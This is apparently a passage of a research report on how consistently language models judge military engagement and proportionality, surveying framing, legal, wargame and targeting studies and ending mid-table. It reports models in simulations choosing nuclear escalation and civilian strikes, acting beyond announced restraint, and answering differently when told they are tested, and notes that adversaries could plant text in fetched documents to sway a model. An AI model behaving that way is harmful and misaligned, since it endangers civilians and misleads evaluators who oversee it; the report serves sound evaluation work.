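Zheng and colleagues tested whether newer models still have this problem. Their main experiment used 24 everyday decisions in organisations, each with a more cautious and a less cautious option, such as checking once more or going ahead. They put a short account before some of the prompts, describing things going well or things going wrong, such as defects or delays, but did not ask the model to agree with it. Each model answered every version ten times in each of six layouts and both option orders, which makes 120 answers per decision. The table shows how often five of the eight models chose the less cautious option.

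| Model | No added account | After an account of failures | After an account of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 0.5% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41% | 0.7% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 20% | 65% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48% | 17% | 62% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 45% | 40% | 69% |

All eight models mostly chose the cautious option after reading about failures and the less cautious one after reading about success. With only 24 decisions, the margins of error are wide, and the 50-point fall for GPT-5.6 Sol could plausibly be anything from 34 to 65 points. Still, the two commercial models in the table shifted more than most of the smaller open ones, so greater capability does not seem to have reduced the effect.

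These shifts are not clearly errors, because neither option was uniquely correct and someone who has just read about defects may have some reason to check again. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran further tests that had correct answers. In one, models had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. The added reviews discussed only features outside the list, such as packaging and appearance, but they more than doubled the probability of choosing the wrong product. Even criticism of the wrong product raised the probability of choosing it by 17 points, compared with 19 for praise, so being mentioned mattered much more than what the review said. In another test, unrelated stories about everyday activities made models more likely to accept false claims about wind energy.

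These are clearly errors, but Zheng and colleagues looked for them only in the five open models. The commercial models had the largest shifts, but in the test where a shift is most defensible. The researchers also ran the commercial models with reasoning switched off. Reasoning may not help, since Qwen3-32B, the one model tested both ways, shifted its decisions more in response to accounts of success when it reasoned first. In reasoning that the researchers examined, the model described the added account as limited evidence but still used it to justify the decision.

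For armed forces, the risk comes from software that fetches documents. A message log for the truck's road might include a paragraph about a mortar attack in another province, or praise for a battery that reacted quickly, neither written as an instruction to the model. Labelling such text as tool output did not reliably help, since four of the five open models still moved in the expected directions. An enemy might also be able to exploit the effect by publishing ordinary-looking text that the software is likely to collect.

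### Legal questions that divide judges

Framing tests need a baseline for how much a model's answers to a hard question can vary when the frame stays the same, and legal tests provide one. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, collected 500 decisions in which a panel of US federal appeal judges had split two to one. They used OpenAI's o1 to condense each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and to change the names. They then sent each case's text, unchanged, to three models 20 times each at temperature zero and recorded each model's choice of which party should win.

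Claude 3.5 favoured different parties in different runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A question counted as unstable if even one of its 20 runs disagreed with the rest. If a model had a 97% chance of favouring the same party in each run of a question, that question would still have about a 46% chance of counting as unstable. GPT-4o and Gemini had many questions on which nearly all the runs agreed, so the 50.4% figure does not mean that Gemini answered half the questions at random. All three models date from 2024.

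A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found none of the analysis unsound. The answers differed in how they weighed the arguments. One question depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary to serve the state's interest, and the model's conclusion on that point changed between runs. The word "excessive" in the rule of proportionality leaves similar room for judgement.

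### The case that people are no better

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme estimate that about 13,000 appeal decisions since 1950 have split two to one and would suit their method. In each case, experienced judges read the same briefs and reached opposite conclusions. Defenders of military AI can reasonably ask why a model should have to be more consistent than the people who now make decisions on lethal force.

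Their best evidence comes from an experiment on proportionality in war. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) found that experts and officers understood the principle and took account of a target's military value, but did not agree on how much civilian harm was acceptable. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* describes the design. The participants were 289 academic experts from 11 countries, 234 officers from the United States and Israel, and a comparison group of 960 Americans without expertise. All read about attacks on an enemy's main headquarters and on a small airbase. They could answer that an attack was acceptable only if it posed no risk to civilians, acceptable with almost any number of deaths, or acceptable up to a number of deaths they specified.

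For the headquarters, the median limit was 125 civilian deaths among the academics who gave a number and 50 among the officers. The middle half of the answers spanned 450 deaths for the academics and 183 for the officers. If planners expected an attack to kill about 50 civilians, roughly half of those officers would find it acceptable. Two officers picked at random would disagree about half the time, which is more often than two runs of the truck model disagree under the same wording.

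Political views also affect expert judgement. In an experiment by Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016), which the Institute also summarises, 331 lawyers and legal academics each assessed one of 16 versions of a planned targeted killing. Among those with hawkish views, 91% judged the operation proportionate, compared with 78% of centrists and 52% of doves. The experts were also more favourable when the goal was more important or the harm to rights was smaller. But the answer a commander gets from a single legal adviser still depends partly on that adviser's political views.

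Judges also show inconsistencies that resemble the order effects in language models. Plonsky, Chen and colleagues examined 386,109 US asylum cases from 1980 to 2013 and found that judges granted requests at much higher rates later in the day's sequence. The cases were probably in random order, and three experiments with lay people showed the same pattern. An earlier study of Israeli parole judges had found the opposite, with more refusals later in a session, but critics have questioned it on several grounds. Gourabathina and colleagues cite research that links a patient's uncertain or emotional tone to differences in the care doctors provide.

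Framing can also affect judgements about killing. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024), in *What I don't know can hurt you*, ran five experiments with 2,204 people on whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous enemy target if doing so would kill a bystander. More than twice as many endorsed the bombing when the bystander's identity was unknown as when the bystander was an innocent civilian. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so under that rule not knowing the bystander's identity should have made little difference.

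On this view, decisions about force would still vary if a model were rejected for giving varying answers, because they would return to officers whose limits differ by more than a hundred deaths and whose consistency nobody has measured. If using the model would also have killed fewer civilians, more civilians would die because it was required to be more consistent than people are.

### Whether the comparison uses the same cases

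Most of the human studies, including the one by De Wijze and colleagues, compare different people with one another, while most tests of language models compare one model with itself. None of these human studies tested for the equivalent of run-to-run inconsistency, which would be an officer judging the same truck twice, without remembering the first time, and reaching different decisions. Stable disagreement between officers is a serious problem for civilians, but an army can reduce it by setting a common limit in its rules of engagement. This would help less if an officer or a model applied the same limit differently each time.

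One part of the proportionality experiment resembles a framing test. The researchers varied the order of the two targets, whether participants first saw an arbitrary number, and whether the attack was in the future or the past. The academics were as susceptible to these irrelevant changes as people without expertise, but the Israel Democracy Institute reports no significant biases among the officers. With only 234 officers, the experiment could have missed small effects. Still, the available evidence on officers, the group that matters most, does not support the claim that they are as easily swayed by framing as models are.

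The officers would also disagree about a particular attack less often than the spread of their numerical limits suggests. The median limit was 50 deaths and the middle half of the answers spanned a range of 183, so at least three-quarters of the limits must have been no higher than 233. Most officers would therefore reject an attack expected to kill 300 civilians, and many would accept one expected to kill very few. They would disagree mostly about attacks between those extremes, so a comparison with a model depends heavily on which cases the tester chooses.

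Choosing the cases can also bias the result in the model's favour. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme selected the 500 appeals because the judges had disagreed on every one. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer in all 20 runs on about 89% of them. If the researchers had instead selected cases on which Claude's runs disagreed, the judges might well have looked more consistent. The judges also had the full record, while the models had only five paragraphs. Claude's consistency was not a sign of accuracy, since its answers matched the court's decision only 53% of the time.

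Cheung and colleagues avoided some of these problems by giving people and models the same dilemmas, and people showed less of both biases. Researchers have also compared models with human experts in wargames. Current evidence suggests that people disagree widely about proportionality, but no one has shown that a trained officer's own decision changes as easily as a model's when only the framing changes.

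### Errors that repeat across every copy

An army can install one model in a thousand vehicles, and all the copies will share its faults. Suppose a hundred units each meet a truck they should leave alone, and the average chance of a wrong "engage" is 20%. If a hundred officers decide independently, they will attack about 20 trucks, usually between 12 and 28. If all the units instead use the same model at temperature zero, with the same template, there may be a 20% chance that the template leads it to misjudge this kind of truck. The average is still 20, but the units will attack either every truck or none.

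Run-to-run inconsistency from sampling makes some of the copies' errors independent, so the total number of errors over many trucks is easier to forecast, much as it is with officers. Errors that come from a shared wording, a shared frame or a bias from training repeat across the copies. A remedy that only made the runs agree would leave these repeated errors in place, and might make the total number of wrongful attacks less predictable.

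People's errors only partly cancel out, because some are shared. Officers attend the same schools and follow the same doctrine, and in both of De Wijze and colleagues' expert groups, American participants accepted more civilian deaths than the others. If asylum judges generally become more lenient during the day, adding more judges does not remove the pattern.

Disagreement between people is useful because it shows that a case is hard. Another run of the same model can reveal run-to-run inconsistency, but it will repeat any bias the runs share. A model from another supplier may not be fully independent either. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test, pairs of models from different companies agreed on 70–79% of the answers, while each model agreed with the court on only 46–54%. Similar training may explain this, although the researchers note that the case summaries could have favoured one side.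 The models were mostly unstable on different questions, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.18, so a second model would still catch some of the first one's unstable answers.

A shared fault is also easier for the army to correct in a model than in its officers. Once testers find a template that misleads the model, they can replace that template in every vehicle, whereas the army would have to retrain every officer to correct a common habit.

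### Training, questions and accountability

Armies limit variation in officers' decisions through training, rules of engagement, legal advice and the threat of punishment for unlawful orders. An officer who does not know what the tube is can ask the drone crew for another pass, and a colleague can challenge her reasoning before anyone fires. A questionnaire leaves out most of these safeguards, so the proportionality experiment probably overstates how differently officers would decide in a functioning headquarters.

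The evidence that training narrows disagreement is mixed. The officers' answers about the headquarters had a smaller range than the academics', but also a smaller median. The range was about 3.7 times the median for the officers and 3.6 times for the academics, so in relative terms the officers agreed no better. Their apparent resistance to the irrelevant changes is better evidence that training helps, though it could reflect who becomes an officer as well as what officers learn. The order of the day's cases still seems to have influenced the asylum judges, who were also professionals.

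A model can have some of the same safeguards. Its designers can let it request another drone pass, and an officer can ask for its reasons, although the reasons it gives may be unreliable. But punishment does not deter a model, so the people who chose, tested and used it would have to be held accountable instead. That gives them a motive to be careful but does not make the model's next answer more consistent. In a decision-support system, the officer's training and legal advisers remain in place, and these safeguards depend on the officer's willingness to question the recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, could weaken that willingness.

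### What repeated testing can settle

The defender's most persuasive reply is that an army can measure a model's inconsistency before relying on it. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave each of their three main models 500 cases 20 times each, for a total of 10,000 requests per model. No officer could judge that many while approaching each one as if for the first time. An army could measure how often a model's decisions about trucks near clinics change under each frame, but it could not test a newly posted lieutenant as thoroughly.

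This is a real advantage, but only for models that someone has tested in this way, and only while the model and the prompts stay the same. The number of possible contexts also grows quickly. If a report may or may not include each of ten irrelevant details, there are 1,024 versions of it, and running each version 20 times takes 20,480 runs for a single truck. Testers have to choose a sample, and they may not think to include a passage that would change the decision. Officers can also receive unexpected reports, and no one knows in advance how each officer will respond.

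A direct comparison of officers and models would settle more than the existing evidence on either. Researchers could give officers and a model the same reports, assign each officer one frame at random, and let both request the information and advice they would have in service. Another group of officers could see the model's recommendation before deciding, as they would with a decision-support system. The researchers would also need to assess whether the decisions were lawful, because LLMs that display less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers, as Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue.

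## What tests show about decisions on war and targeting

Researchers have tested language models on decisions about war mostly through wargames, in which players make choices in an invented conflict. These tests are closer to decisions on lethal force than tests about refunds or patient messages are, but the model mostly decides what a country should do in a crisis, not whether a unit should fire on a particular object.

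In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models act for invented nations. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated suddenly and without a reliable pattern, in rare cases as far as nuclear use. The group's policy brief, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), reports that the most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one without reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards the answers people prefer. One model is too few to show that the lack of this training caused its behaviour.

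Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly susceptible to the framing of the scenario. Jensen and colleagues write more cautiously that the models' responses can be more aggressive. The comparison concerns how aggressive the answers were, and greater aggression does not imply less consistency.

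### Twenty answers to one crisis

In the founding study of inconsistency in this field, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise the US president in a modified version of the same wargame. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats manoeuvre dangerously close to American ships near the Taiwan Strait and fire on a helicopter taking security personnel to a damaged destroyer. Nobody reports casualties, and the American commander does not fire back. Each model then writes a paragraph, in its own words, recommending what to do.

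Writing free-text answers is closer to real staff work than choosing from a list of options, but the answers are harder to compare. Shrivastava and colleagues compared them using BERTScore, in which a separate language model represents each token in two answers as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. BERTScore matches each token with the most similar one in the other answer and combines the similarities into a single score. The researchers subtracted this score from 1 to measure inconsistency, which is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones.

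To interpret the inconsistency scores, the researchers altered answers to general-knowledge questions in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, and changing the order of words or sentences gave 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping the wording as similar as possible gave 0.37. They therefore treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning.

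Researchers ran five models at temperature 1 and collected 20 sets of 20 answers from each, with every answer in a set responding to the same prompt. They scored each set's inconsistency by averaging the differences between all 190 pairs of answers. All five models scored well above what synonyms or reordering would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent.

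The pairs that the researchers print show what the scores mean in practice.

| Inconsistency | Model | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Express regret, propose talks, hold current positions | The same, with orders not to engage unless directly threatened |
| 0.39 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Open direct contact, seek a diplomatic solution | Request a ceasefire and negotiations |
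| 0.65 | GPT-4o | Pull the task force back | Keep it in a defensive posture and reinforce the destroyer |
| 0.72 | GPT-4o mini | Send more ships to ensure overwhelming force | Move the task force further away and watch with drones |
| 0.73 | GPT-4 | Withdraw the destroyer, send no more personnel | Call a UN meeting, set up a hotline, buy automated defences, allow non-lethal measures |

The difference between the two responses at 0.25 would matter little to a commander, while the two at 0.72 would send ships in opposite directions. Yet the pair at 0.73, which matches the score of the least consistent set, contains two fairly restrained plans that differ mostly in their details. The score is therefore good evidence that the texts differ in meaning, but a weaker guide to how much the decisions differ. A tester would need human judges, or a fixed list of actions, to find out how often the advice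 changed from advancing to withdrawing.

All five models answered more consistently when the researchers continued the story of the crisis. In the continuation, an American destroyer opened fire and killed fishermen, and China then either called for calm or claimed control of the surrounding sea and air. Consistency improved in both versions. The researchers suggest that a specific incident leaves fewer reasonable responses than a general crisis. If so, a question as narrow as "engage or hold?" might produce still more agreement, although the remaining disagreements would be more serious.

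### Whether rewording matters more than sampling

According to the abstract of the study's October 2024 version, inconsistency from reworded but equivalent prompts "can exceed response inconsistency from temperature sampling" for most of the models. The results in the body do not support this for prompts that really were equivalent.

For that experiment, Shrivastava and colleagues wrote two alternatives to each bullet point in the prompt and combined the versions at random into 20 rewordings. They sent each rewording once at temperature 0 to the four OpenAI models. The answers to the rewordings varied significantly less than repeated answers to a single prompt at temperature 1. For three of the models, they varied about as much as answers sampled at temperature 0.2, and for GPT-4 they varied less.

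A second experiment went beyond rewording by moving the crisis to places such as Ukraine or the waters around Cyprus, switching the country that the model advised, or telling the model that its decision was final. Inconsistency rose to roughly the level produced by sampling at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.8, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo to the level produced at 1.2. The abstract may be referring to this experiment, but sound advice to Greece might well differ from sound advice to France. The study's NeurIPS abstract omits the claim about rewording and reports only the inconsistency between repeated answers.

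The data support the narrower conclusion that rewording alone can change the advice even without random sampling. In these models, it changed the advice less than sampling at ordinary temperatures did. Server effects might account for some of the difference between wordings, because the researchers took only one answer per wording and did not repeat identical prompts at temperature zero as a baseline. They left Claude out of the experiment because its supplier did not guarantee identical outputs at temperature zero.

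In use, rewording and sampling would usually act together. The models are also old, so the comparison may not hold for current systems.

### Choosing from a fixed list

In Jensen and colleagues' Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, eight newer models answered each prompt five times, choosing from a fixed list of actions. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by inserting different countries and adding sentences. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

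On average, all five answers agreed on 43% of those prompts, but the rate varied widely between models. The last column of the table below shows how often the five answers included both a nuclear option and a non-nuclear one.

| Model | All five answers agree | Nuclear and non-nuclear answers to one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
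| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Some disagreements were smaller, such as recommending the threat of conventional force in one run and its use in the next. But on 11% of the prompts, the same model recommended no escalation in one run and a nuclear option in another. For DeepSeek, 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which at least one other run gave a non-nuclear answer, so an officer who asked again could easily have received different advice.

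Consistency was not a reliable sign of restraint. A ministry that selected a model only for its consistency on escalation would have picked Gemini, which chose no escalation more often than any other model but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

Agreement also depended on the subject. On whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, all five answers agreed for 99% of prompts, because the models almost always advised against it. Easy questions like these can make any of the eight models look consistent.

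A simple preference for one position in the shuffled list explains little of the disagreement on escalation. The models chose each of the five positions between about 17% and 23% of the time, close to the 20% expected if position did not matter. Jensen and colleagues conclude that position is not a major practical concern.

That conclusion is too relaxed for questions with two options. When the choice was whether to cooperate with an arms-control agreement, Llama chose the second option 65% of the time. Let a be its rate of cooperating when "cooperate" came first and b its rate when "cooperate" came second. If the two orders were equally common, the share of answers in second position is

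½(1 − a) + ½b = 0.653,

which gives b − a = 0.305. Llama was about 31 percentage points more likely to recommend cooperation when that option came second. It was the worst of the eight models, and Gemini showed no clear effect. But "engage or hold" also has two options, so an effect of this size could decide many attacks.

Part of the inconsistency may come from forcing a mixed recommendation into a single category. When the researchers reran some prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers. In those answers, they usually proposed a combination of the listed actions or attached conditions to one of them.

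### Threats, deadlines and the country concerned

Jensen and colleagues also compared each escalation prompt with a version that added framing sentences, which said that the crisis threatened the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The added sentences increased the rate of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. A version that mentioned a tactical strike instead had a significant effect only on DeepSeek.

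These effects are modest, and not all of them are errors, since a threat to a state's survival is a relevant fact. The researchers added that threat and the mention of a strike together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Still, the result is evidence that not every alarming sentence pushes every model towards extreme force.

Changing the country that the model advised had a larger effect. Averaged over the models, the rate of nuclear options was 31% when the prompt named North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may again be appropriate, since states have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes cited them. For targeting, a comparable test would check whether a model judges the same truck differently when the report names another army or region. Under the law of war, the attacker's nationality alone would not make a civilian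 a lawful target.

The language of the prompt may also affect a model's advice. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English. Coalition members who work in different languages could therefore get different advice from the same model. The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark does not test for this because all its prompts are in English.

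Payne studied another kind of pressure, an approaching deadline. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games, 12 with a stated deadline and nine without. On each turn, both players simultaneously chose one of 30 described actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne assigned each action a number that the models did not see, such as 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

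GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Its median peak escalation was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both conditions.

The difference is large but comes from only six and eight appearances. If each appearance were independent and the deadline made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in the same direction would occur about three times in a thousand. Confounding is a harder problem, because the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the time limit from the rest of the story, although he thinks the pattern across scenarios points to the deadline.

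Even if the deadline caused the change, GPT-5.2 was not necessarily being inconsistent. A losing player with one turn left has a reason to gamble that a player with twenty turns left does not. Either way, a model that looks restrained without a deadline may act differently under one, and decisions to fire often come with deadlines. Tests of the truck case should therefore include prompts in which the truck will drive out of range within a minute.

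The game also recorded whether a model did what it announced. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but in 70% of cases at the middle level it went further than it had announced. Bluffing an opponent is part of such a game, so this does not show that the model would mislead its own commander. It does mean that a model's declaration of restraint is poor evidence of what it will do next.

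GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because a random accident built into the game raised its choice to that level. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. Payne also found that no model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, however badly it was losing.

### Choosing targets

Drinkall tested targeting more directly by recording which objects models chose to strike. He adapted Rivera and colleagues' simulations to an air conflict and ran 30 simulations each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model controlled all six nations for 14 turns, selecting three actions per nation each turn. The 30 available actions included messages, cyber operations and strikes on specified kinds of target. Five of the targets were military, five purely civilian, and five dual-use, such as a bridge or a power facility that serves both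 soldiers and civilians.

All three models struck civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. If a breach means at least one such strike in a simulation, as the figures suggest, these rates correspond to 5 and 20 simulations out of 30. On that reading, an evaluator who ran only one or two simulations of the model with the lowest rate would probably have seen no violation.

The models also differed widely. Llama selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. Each simulation allows up to 252 actions (six nations each taking up to three actions in each of 14 turns), so these averages were about 1.4% and 0.4% of the maximum. The percentages are small, but the civilian targets included a hospital and a refugee camp, and an army could not accept even one such choice as a tolerable error.

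Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of deaths, averaged from three historical attacks. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths and one on a hospital as 210. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 deaths in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. He presents these values as rough measures for comparing models, since real losses depend on things like warnings and the time of day. The increase still suggests that testing only the opening moves would miss part of the problem.

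These simulations cannot show how consistently a model makes a single decision. Each model's 30 simulations were split evenly among three regions, so some of the variation in results may come from the setting. The nations also reacted to one another. If one nation struck a port on the second turn, the others received a different prompt on the third, so the simulations diverged. To measure run-to-run inconsistency in the choice of target, a tester could save the prompt from one turn and send it to the model many times.

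### When the model can tell that it is a test

All these results come from tests, and a model may answer differently when a prompt reveals that it is being tested. This change in behaviour is called evaluation reactivity. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) measured it by adding a single sentence to the prompt.

Chupilkin's prompt gave the model the role of a country's leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to force another government to change its policy. The prompt described the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost each as either low or high, which gave 32 combinations. The model rated its willingness to order the war from 0 to 100. Twenty models from 13 developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rated every combination ten times with the scenario alone and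 ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" placed before it, for a total of 12,800 judgements.

Average willingness fell from 20.72 to 7.29, a drop of 13.43 points (95% confidence interval 10.65 to 16.20). It fell for all 20 models, with the smallest drop for Gemini 3.5 Flash (5.41 points) and the largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (26.77 points, from 26.83 to 0.06).

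The sentence also changed which features mattered most. Without it, the probability of success had the largest effect on the rating for 17 models and civilian victims for the other three. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models and success for eight. Because the ratings bunched near zero with the sentence, Chupilkin rescaled each model's ratings so that both conditions had the same spread. The table gives the average effect of changing each feature from low to high, in standard deviations of the rescaled ratings.

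| Feature | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | +1.14 | +0.79 |
| Domestic support | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| Civilian victims | −0.81 | −0.88 |
| Military victims | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Economic cost | −0.29 | −0.08 |

The table gives little evidence that the sentence made the models more sensitive to civilian victims. The effect of civilian victims rose only slightly, and the increase could be due to chance. Civilian victims became the most influential factor mainly because the probability of success lost influence. The relative weight on civilian victims rose in 12 models and fell in eight.

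Since the sentence changed how the models responded to the facts, the size of the error depends on the case. A reviewer therefore can't predict behaviour in use by adding 13 points to every test result, which would work only if the sentence had lowered every rating by that amount. In a targeting test, a model that recognised the test might give little weight to the military value of a truck and appear very cautious. In service it might give that value much more weight, and the reviewer would have approved a decision rule that the model does not follow.

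A test that a model can recognise may also make its answers look more stable than they are. With the sentence present, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered zero almost every time, whatever the prompt said about casualties or success. Repeated runs and paraphrased prompts would therefore give nearly identical answers, and the model would pass a consistency test partly because it had almost stopped responding to relevant facts.

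Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and the experiment cannot show why their behavior changed. The sentence mentions human values as well as a test, so a model may have treated it as an instruction to give those values more weight. Comparing it with a sentence such as "You are tested for accuracy", and with a neutral one of the same length, would help distinguish these explanations. The experiment also used only one very direct sentence, and models would seldom be told so plainly that they were being tested in a real test.

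Less direct signs are common, however. Shrivastava and colleagues used a prompt that describes the crisis as a wargame, fictitious and purely hypothetical. This wording gives a model grounds to treat the scenario differently from a live report, even without an added sentence about alignment. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. A model might be more willing to recommend force when it is told that nobody real will die.

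Chupilkin recommends varying, among other things, whether the model is told that it is being tested. A weapons review would run the same cases with and without signs of an evaluation, then compare how often the model chooses "engage" and how each fact affects its choice. Prompts taken from the logs of a real exercise, in the format that the fielded software produces, would contain fewer of these signs than prompts written for a laboratory. If the two sets of results differ, those from the more realistic prompts deserve more weight.

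### From a national crisis to a single engagement

None of the studies described here repeatedly tested a model, under several wordings, on whether to engage or hold fire on a single object of uncertain identity. Drinkall's simulations come nearest, but their list of actions identifies a hospital as such, whereas in the truck case nobody knows what the tube is. Drinkall also cites Mavi and colleagues, who gave models unlawful targeting orders and recorded whether they refused. Refusing a plainly illegal order is a different skill from judging an ambiguous report.

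Percentages from wargames may overstate how inconsistent models are in engagement decisions. Questions of national strategy often have several defensible answers. Two good advisers could disagree about whether to withdraw a destroyer, and an adviser who offers a different reasonable plan each time can even be useful while a staff is still collecting ideas. In an engagement, the law and the rules of engagement exclude many answers that a strategist could defend. Jensen and colleagues also have no human answers to compare with their models', so their 43% does not show that experts would do better.

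The percentages could also understate the inconsistency. The wargame prompts are tidy and complete, while reports from a patrol are hurried, partial and sometimes contradictory. Chupilkin's prompts label casualties "low" or "high", so the model doesn't have to judge how many are too many, which is the hardest part of proportionality. Real engagement decisions may also be the ones on which a model is least consistent, because clear cases seldom need advice. Giving a model fewer options doesn't guarantee more consistent answers, as Llama's preference for the second of two options shows.

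The studies also tested only general products, whereas a fielded system would have its own standing instructions, documents and tools, and perhaps further training on military material. Drinkall thinks it plausible that the tendencies he found would survive such training, because developers find it difficult to remove what a model has already learned, but he does not claim to predict how specially adapted systems behave. Jensen and colleagues say that anyone using a configured system should test it separately, which is the safer position. A supplier can't dismiss the published results merely because its product is different, but those results don't measure how that product behaves.

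The designs of these studies can be applied to the truck case more easily than their numerical results. A tester could vary five yes-or-no facts in the report: whether the drone crew has identified the tube as a weapon, whether anyone has fired from the truck, whether patients are in the clinic, whether the truck is about to leave, and whether another drone pass is possible. Testing all 32 combinations in several wordings and both option orders would show which facts change the decision and how often it changes when the facts stay the same. Lawyers could mark in advance the reports for which only "hold" would be lawful. Choosing "engage" for one of those reports would count as a failure even if the model did so in every run.

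## How many trials a claim of stability needs

Suppose lawyers have marked a set of reports for which only "hold" would be lawful, and a model answers "hold" in every test run. This result rules out a high rate of wrongful "engage" answers. The upper limit it supports for that rate depends mostly on the number of different cases tested, which may be much smaller than the number of runs a supplier advertises.

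### What a clean record proves

Let p be the true failure rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. A tester can rule out any value of p that would make a clean record very unlikely, and the usual convention is to draw the line at a chance of 5%. The 95% upper bound is therefore the value of p for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

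p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, if a model completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Thus 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the model fails less than 1% of the time, and a claim of less than 1 in 100,000 needs 300,000. Twenty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 14%.

The bound is an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be far lower. If one trial fails, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and the tester needs about 475 trials to support the same 1% bound. A model only slightly better than the 1% target will usually fail the 300-trial test. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, the chance of 300 clean trials is only 22%. A supplier who wants a 90% chance of passing needs a model that fails about once in 2,850 trials.

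The calculation also assumes that the tester fixes the number of trials beforehand and counts every attempt. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing a 300-trial test by luck. If the supplier can make ten attempts with fresh cases and report only the best, that chance rises to 40%.

Competitions between suppliers have a similar effect. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October 2026 letter on Project Agincourt, an initiative to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. According to the letter, "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the Pentagon expands. If twenty systems that each fail 5% of the time go through thirty independent trials apiece, about four will finish without a failure. The winners would need a new test before anyone could treat their records as evidence of a low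 failure rate.

### Why repeated runs count for less

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and repeated runs of one case are not independent. A model that holds fire on a truck once will probably hold fire on it again, so the tester learns less from running that case again than from running a new one, and at temperature zero may learn almost nothing from the repeat.

To work out how much less, suppose a test has k cases with m runs each, and score every run 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Let σ² be the variance of one score and ρ the correlation between two runs of the same case, and assume that different cases are independent. The total score for a case is the sum of its m runs. The variance of that sum contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ²:

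mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With independent runs, the variance would be just mσ². The term in brackets is therefore the factor by which the correlation inflates it, and statisticians call this factor the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. With 50 cases, 20 runs each and an assumed correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.6 = 12.4. The 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 81 independent trials, and the upper bound after a clean record rises from 0.3% to about 3.7%. The table applies the same correlation to other ways of allocating the runs.

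| Cases | Runs per case | Total runs | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
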